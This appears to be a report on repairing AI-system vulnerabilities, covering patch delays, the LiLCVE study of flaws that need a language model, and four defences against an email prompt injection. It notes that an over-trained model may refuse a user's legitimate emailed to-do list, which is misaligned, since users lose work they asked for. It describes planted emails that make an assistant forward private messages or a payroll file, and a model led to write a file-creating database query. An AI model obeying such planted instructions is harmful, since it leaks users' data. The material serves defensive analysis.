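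A published fix protects only those who install it. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. An older study found that half of the vulnerable computers had a patch after 27 days if updates installed silently, and after 41 days if owners installed them by hand, as most drone owners do. In demonstrations, language models have built working attacks from published fixes within hours, but records of real attacks don't yet show exploitation speeding up. Among flaws that the US government lists as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time to listing has stayed between two and five days since 2022.

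For ordinary code, repair now looks more likely than discovery to be the bottleneck. This conclusion should not be extended to an agent that follows instructions planted in an email. The flaws on Anthropic's public list are mostly memory errors and other coding faults, which a test input can trigger and a few changed lines can remove.

### When the model is part of the exploit

Even vulnerability records for AI software contain few flaws that depend on a model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Only 41 had exploits that required a language model to do something, such as write a database query or choose a tool. Another 75 were in software built around language models, but an attacker could exploit them without involving the model. The two groups make up the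 LiLCVE dataset.

The team tested 20 repair configurations on these flaws, pairing each of five coding tools with four models. A repair counted as a success if the software still built, blocked every test attack and passed every test of its normal functions.

| | Model is part of the exploit (41 flaws) | Model is not needed (75 flaws) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average repair success | 25.8% | 36.6% |
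| Best configuration | 53.7% | 60.0% |
| Median size of the official fix | 43 changed lines | 14 changed lines |
| Average cost per successful repair, by configuration | $0.07 to $10.11 | $0.05 to $4.12 |

Some of the difference in success may come from other features of the flaws. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for all the factors they considered, including programming language and severity, the odds of repairing a flaw in the first group were 0.776 times those in the second. Starting from 36.6 per cent, that corresponds to a success rate of about 31 per cent rather than 26. In their results table, the counts by category don't match the total for four configurations, although these errors cancel out in the average.

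Neither group was consistently cheaper to repair. With GPT-4o, the OpenHands tool cost $10.11 per successful repair in the first group and $4.12 in the second. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it cost $0.51 and $0.83. These figures cover model fees but not the wages of anyone who reviews the patches, which would be the larger expense in most projects.

The seven flaws most like the email assistant's involve the model choosing a tool or filling in the tool's arguments. No configuration repaired more than two of them.

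One failed repair involved LlamaIndex, a library that lets a model write database queries. An attacker could get the model to write a query that attached a new database, which created a file on the server. The repair tool's patch blocked any query containing certain words, including "attach", so it also rejected harmless queries. LlamaIndex's developers instead made the database itself block the action, however the query was worded. The most common failure overall was a patch that kept the software working but left a way to attack it.

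The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model. This makes them repeatable, but they show only whether the surrounding software stays safe after an attacker has fooled the model. LiLCVE also includes only flaws with an official fix, because the team needed one to build its tests, so it leaves out any flaw for which developers never found a patch.

### Four repairs for one injection flaw

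When a planted email makes an assistant forward private messages, all the conventional software may be working as its programmers intended. The mistake comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An engineer usually can't find and correct the few that made the model act on the email. The developer has to change the model's general behaviour or limit the damage it can do, and there are four common ways to do this.

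| Repair | Main cost | What it leaves open | How to show that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the model | Training, and new tests of everything else the model does | Attacks unlike those used in training | New adaptive attacks succeed less often than on the old version |
| Filter incoming mail | Harmless emails that the filter blocks | Wording the filter doesn't recognise | Attackers who know about the filter still fail, and it blocks little real mail |
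| Let the assistant send only to approved recipients | Tasks that involve anyone else | Private material sent to an approved recipient | The harness refuses every forbidden call |
| Ask the user before sending | The user's time and attention | Bad requests that the user approves | Users reject staged bad requests during ordinary work |

Retraining can protect every customer of a hosted assistant at once without removing any features, but it is hard to prove that retraining helped. If attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time before and 0.5 per cent afterwards, the developer would need about 860 attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The attacks have to be new, because a model will probably do better on those it has trained against.

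A filter is quicker to install, but attacks are so rare that most of the emails it flags can be harmless. If a company receives 10,000 emails a day and five are attacks, a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other mail will flag about 105 emails, of which about 100 will be harmless. Staff who lose 100 genuine emails a day will want a looser filter, which will miss more attacks.

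The recipient list is the easiest of the four to test. A short test program can replace the model and request every forbidden action, as if an attacker had complete control. The harness should refuse each request, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how often an attack would fool the model. But the list doesn't restrict what the assistant sends, so a planted email could still make it send Dana the payroll file unless a policy like CaMeL's blocks it.

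Human approval can catch that mistake if the user looks at the attachment. Suppose the model obeys 2 per cent of planted emails and the user rejects nine out of ten of the resulting requests. If the two failures are independent, 0.2 per cent of attacks succeed. But an email that looks like a routine office procedure may convince both the model and the user, so the rate could be closer to 2 per cent. A company can measure how often users approve bad requests by mixing staged ones into their ordinary work. If users reject all of 50 staged requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as 6 per cent under the 3/n rule.

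For this flaw, the recipient list is the best first repair, because a developer can show that it works even if the model fails. Retraining and approval can help against the attacks that the list allows. An assistant that answers letters from the public can't use such a list, so removing its access to private files would be better. Vendors may resist these restrictions because customers notice the loss of a feature sooner than the lack of a safeguard. AWS, for example, first responded to AgentCore's broad default permissions with a warning and narrowed them only months later.

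### Failures that do not reproduce

If an attack works 2 per cent of the time and a vendor tries to reproduce it 20 times, there is a 67 per cent chance that every attempt will fail (0.98²⁰). The vendor may then close a genuine report. It would need about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Twenty failed attempts after a repair do not show that the repair worked either, because they would probably all have failed without it.

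Reproducing the failure also requires the exact version of the model and everything it had read, including its memory and the results of earlier tool calls. A report that contains only the malicious email may leave out the part of the conversation that made the attack work. Even with a complete record, the output can differ, because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

Unsanctioned actions are harder still to reproduce, because there is no malicious email to send again. If an agent deletes the wrong file in 8 per cent of runs, there is a 43 per cent chance that ten repeat runs will all pass without the error. In the Hugging Face breach, agents acted on messages from many other agents, so rerunning one alone would probably not produce the same behaviour.

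The replay method used for LiLCVE can help with part of this problem. A developer saves the harmful tool call from the log and sends it to the repaired harness, which either blocks it or doesn't. The result will be the same every time. But this method can test only repairs outside the model, so a developer can't use it to check whether retraining has made the harmful call less likely.

### Repairs that an update can undo

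Developers of ordinary software keep a test for each bug they fix and run it on every new version. If the test fails, someone has probably brought the bug back. With a model, a saved attack may succeed again by chance, even if the fix is still in place.

Suppose a developer replays 200 saved attacks on every new version, and each normally succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Two successes are typical, but about one version in 20 will produce five or more even if the model is no worse. If the true rate doubles to 2 per cent, five or more attacks will succeed only 37 per cent of the time. A developer who investigates only after five or more successes will miss most regressions of this size and sometimes investigate a model that is no worse. If the developer replays each attack ten times, the expected counts become 20 and 40, which are much easier to tell apart.

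A model update can also make the assistant too cautious. A model trained to reject instructions in emails may ignore an emailed to-do list that the user asked it to follow. The developer therefore needs to test the updated model on both ordinary tasks and attacks, as Ma and colleagues did for code.

A company can sometimes postpone an update and keep the version it has tested, but it keeps any weaknesses the update fixes, and the supplier may eventually withdraw the old version. Testing each new version thoroughly may take longer than the supplier allows. If a thorough search for new attacks takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every month, the company will never finish testing one version before the next arrives.
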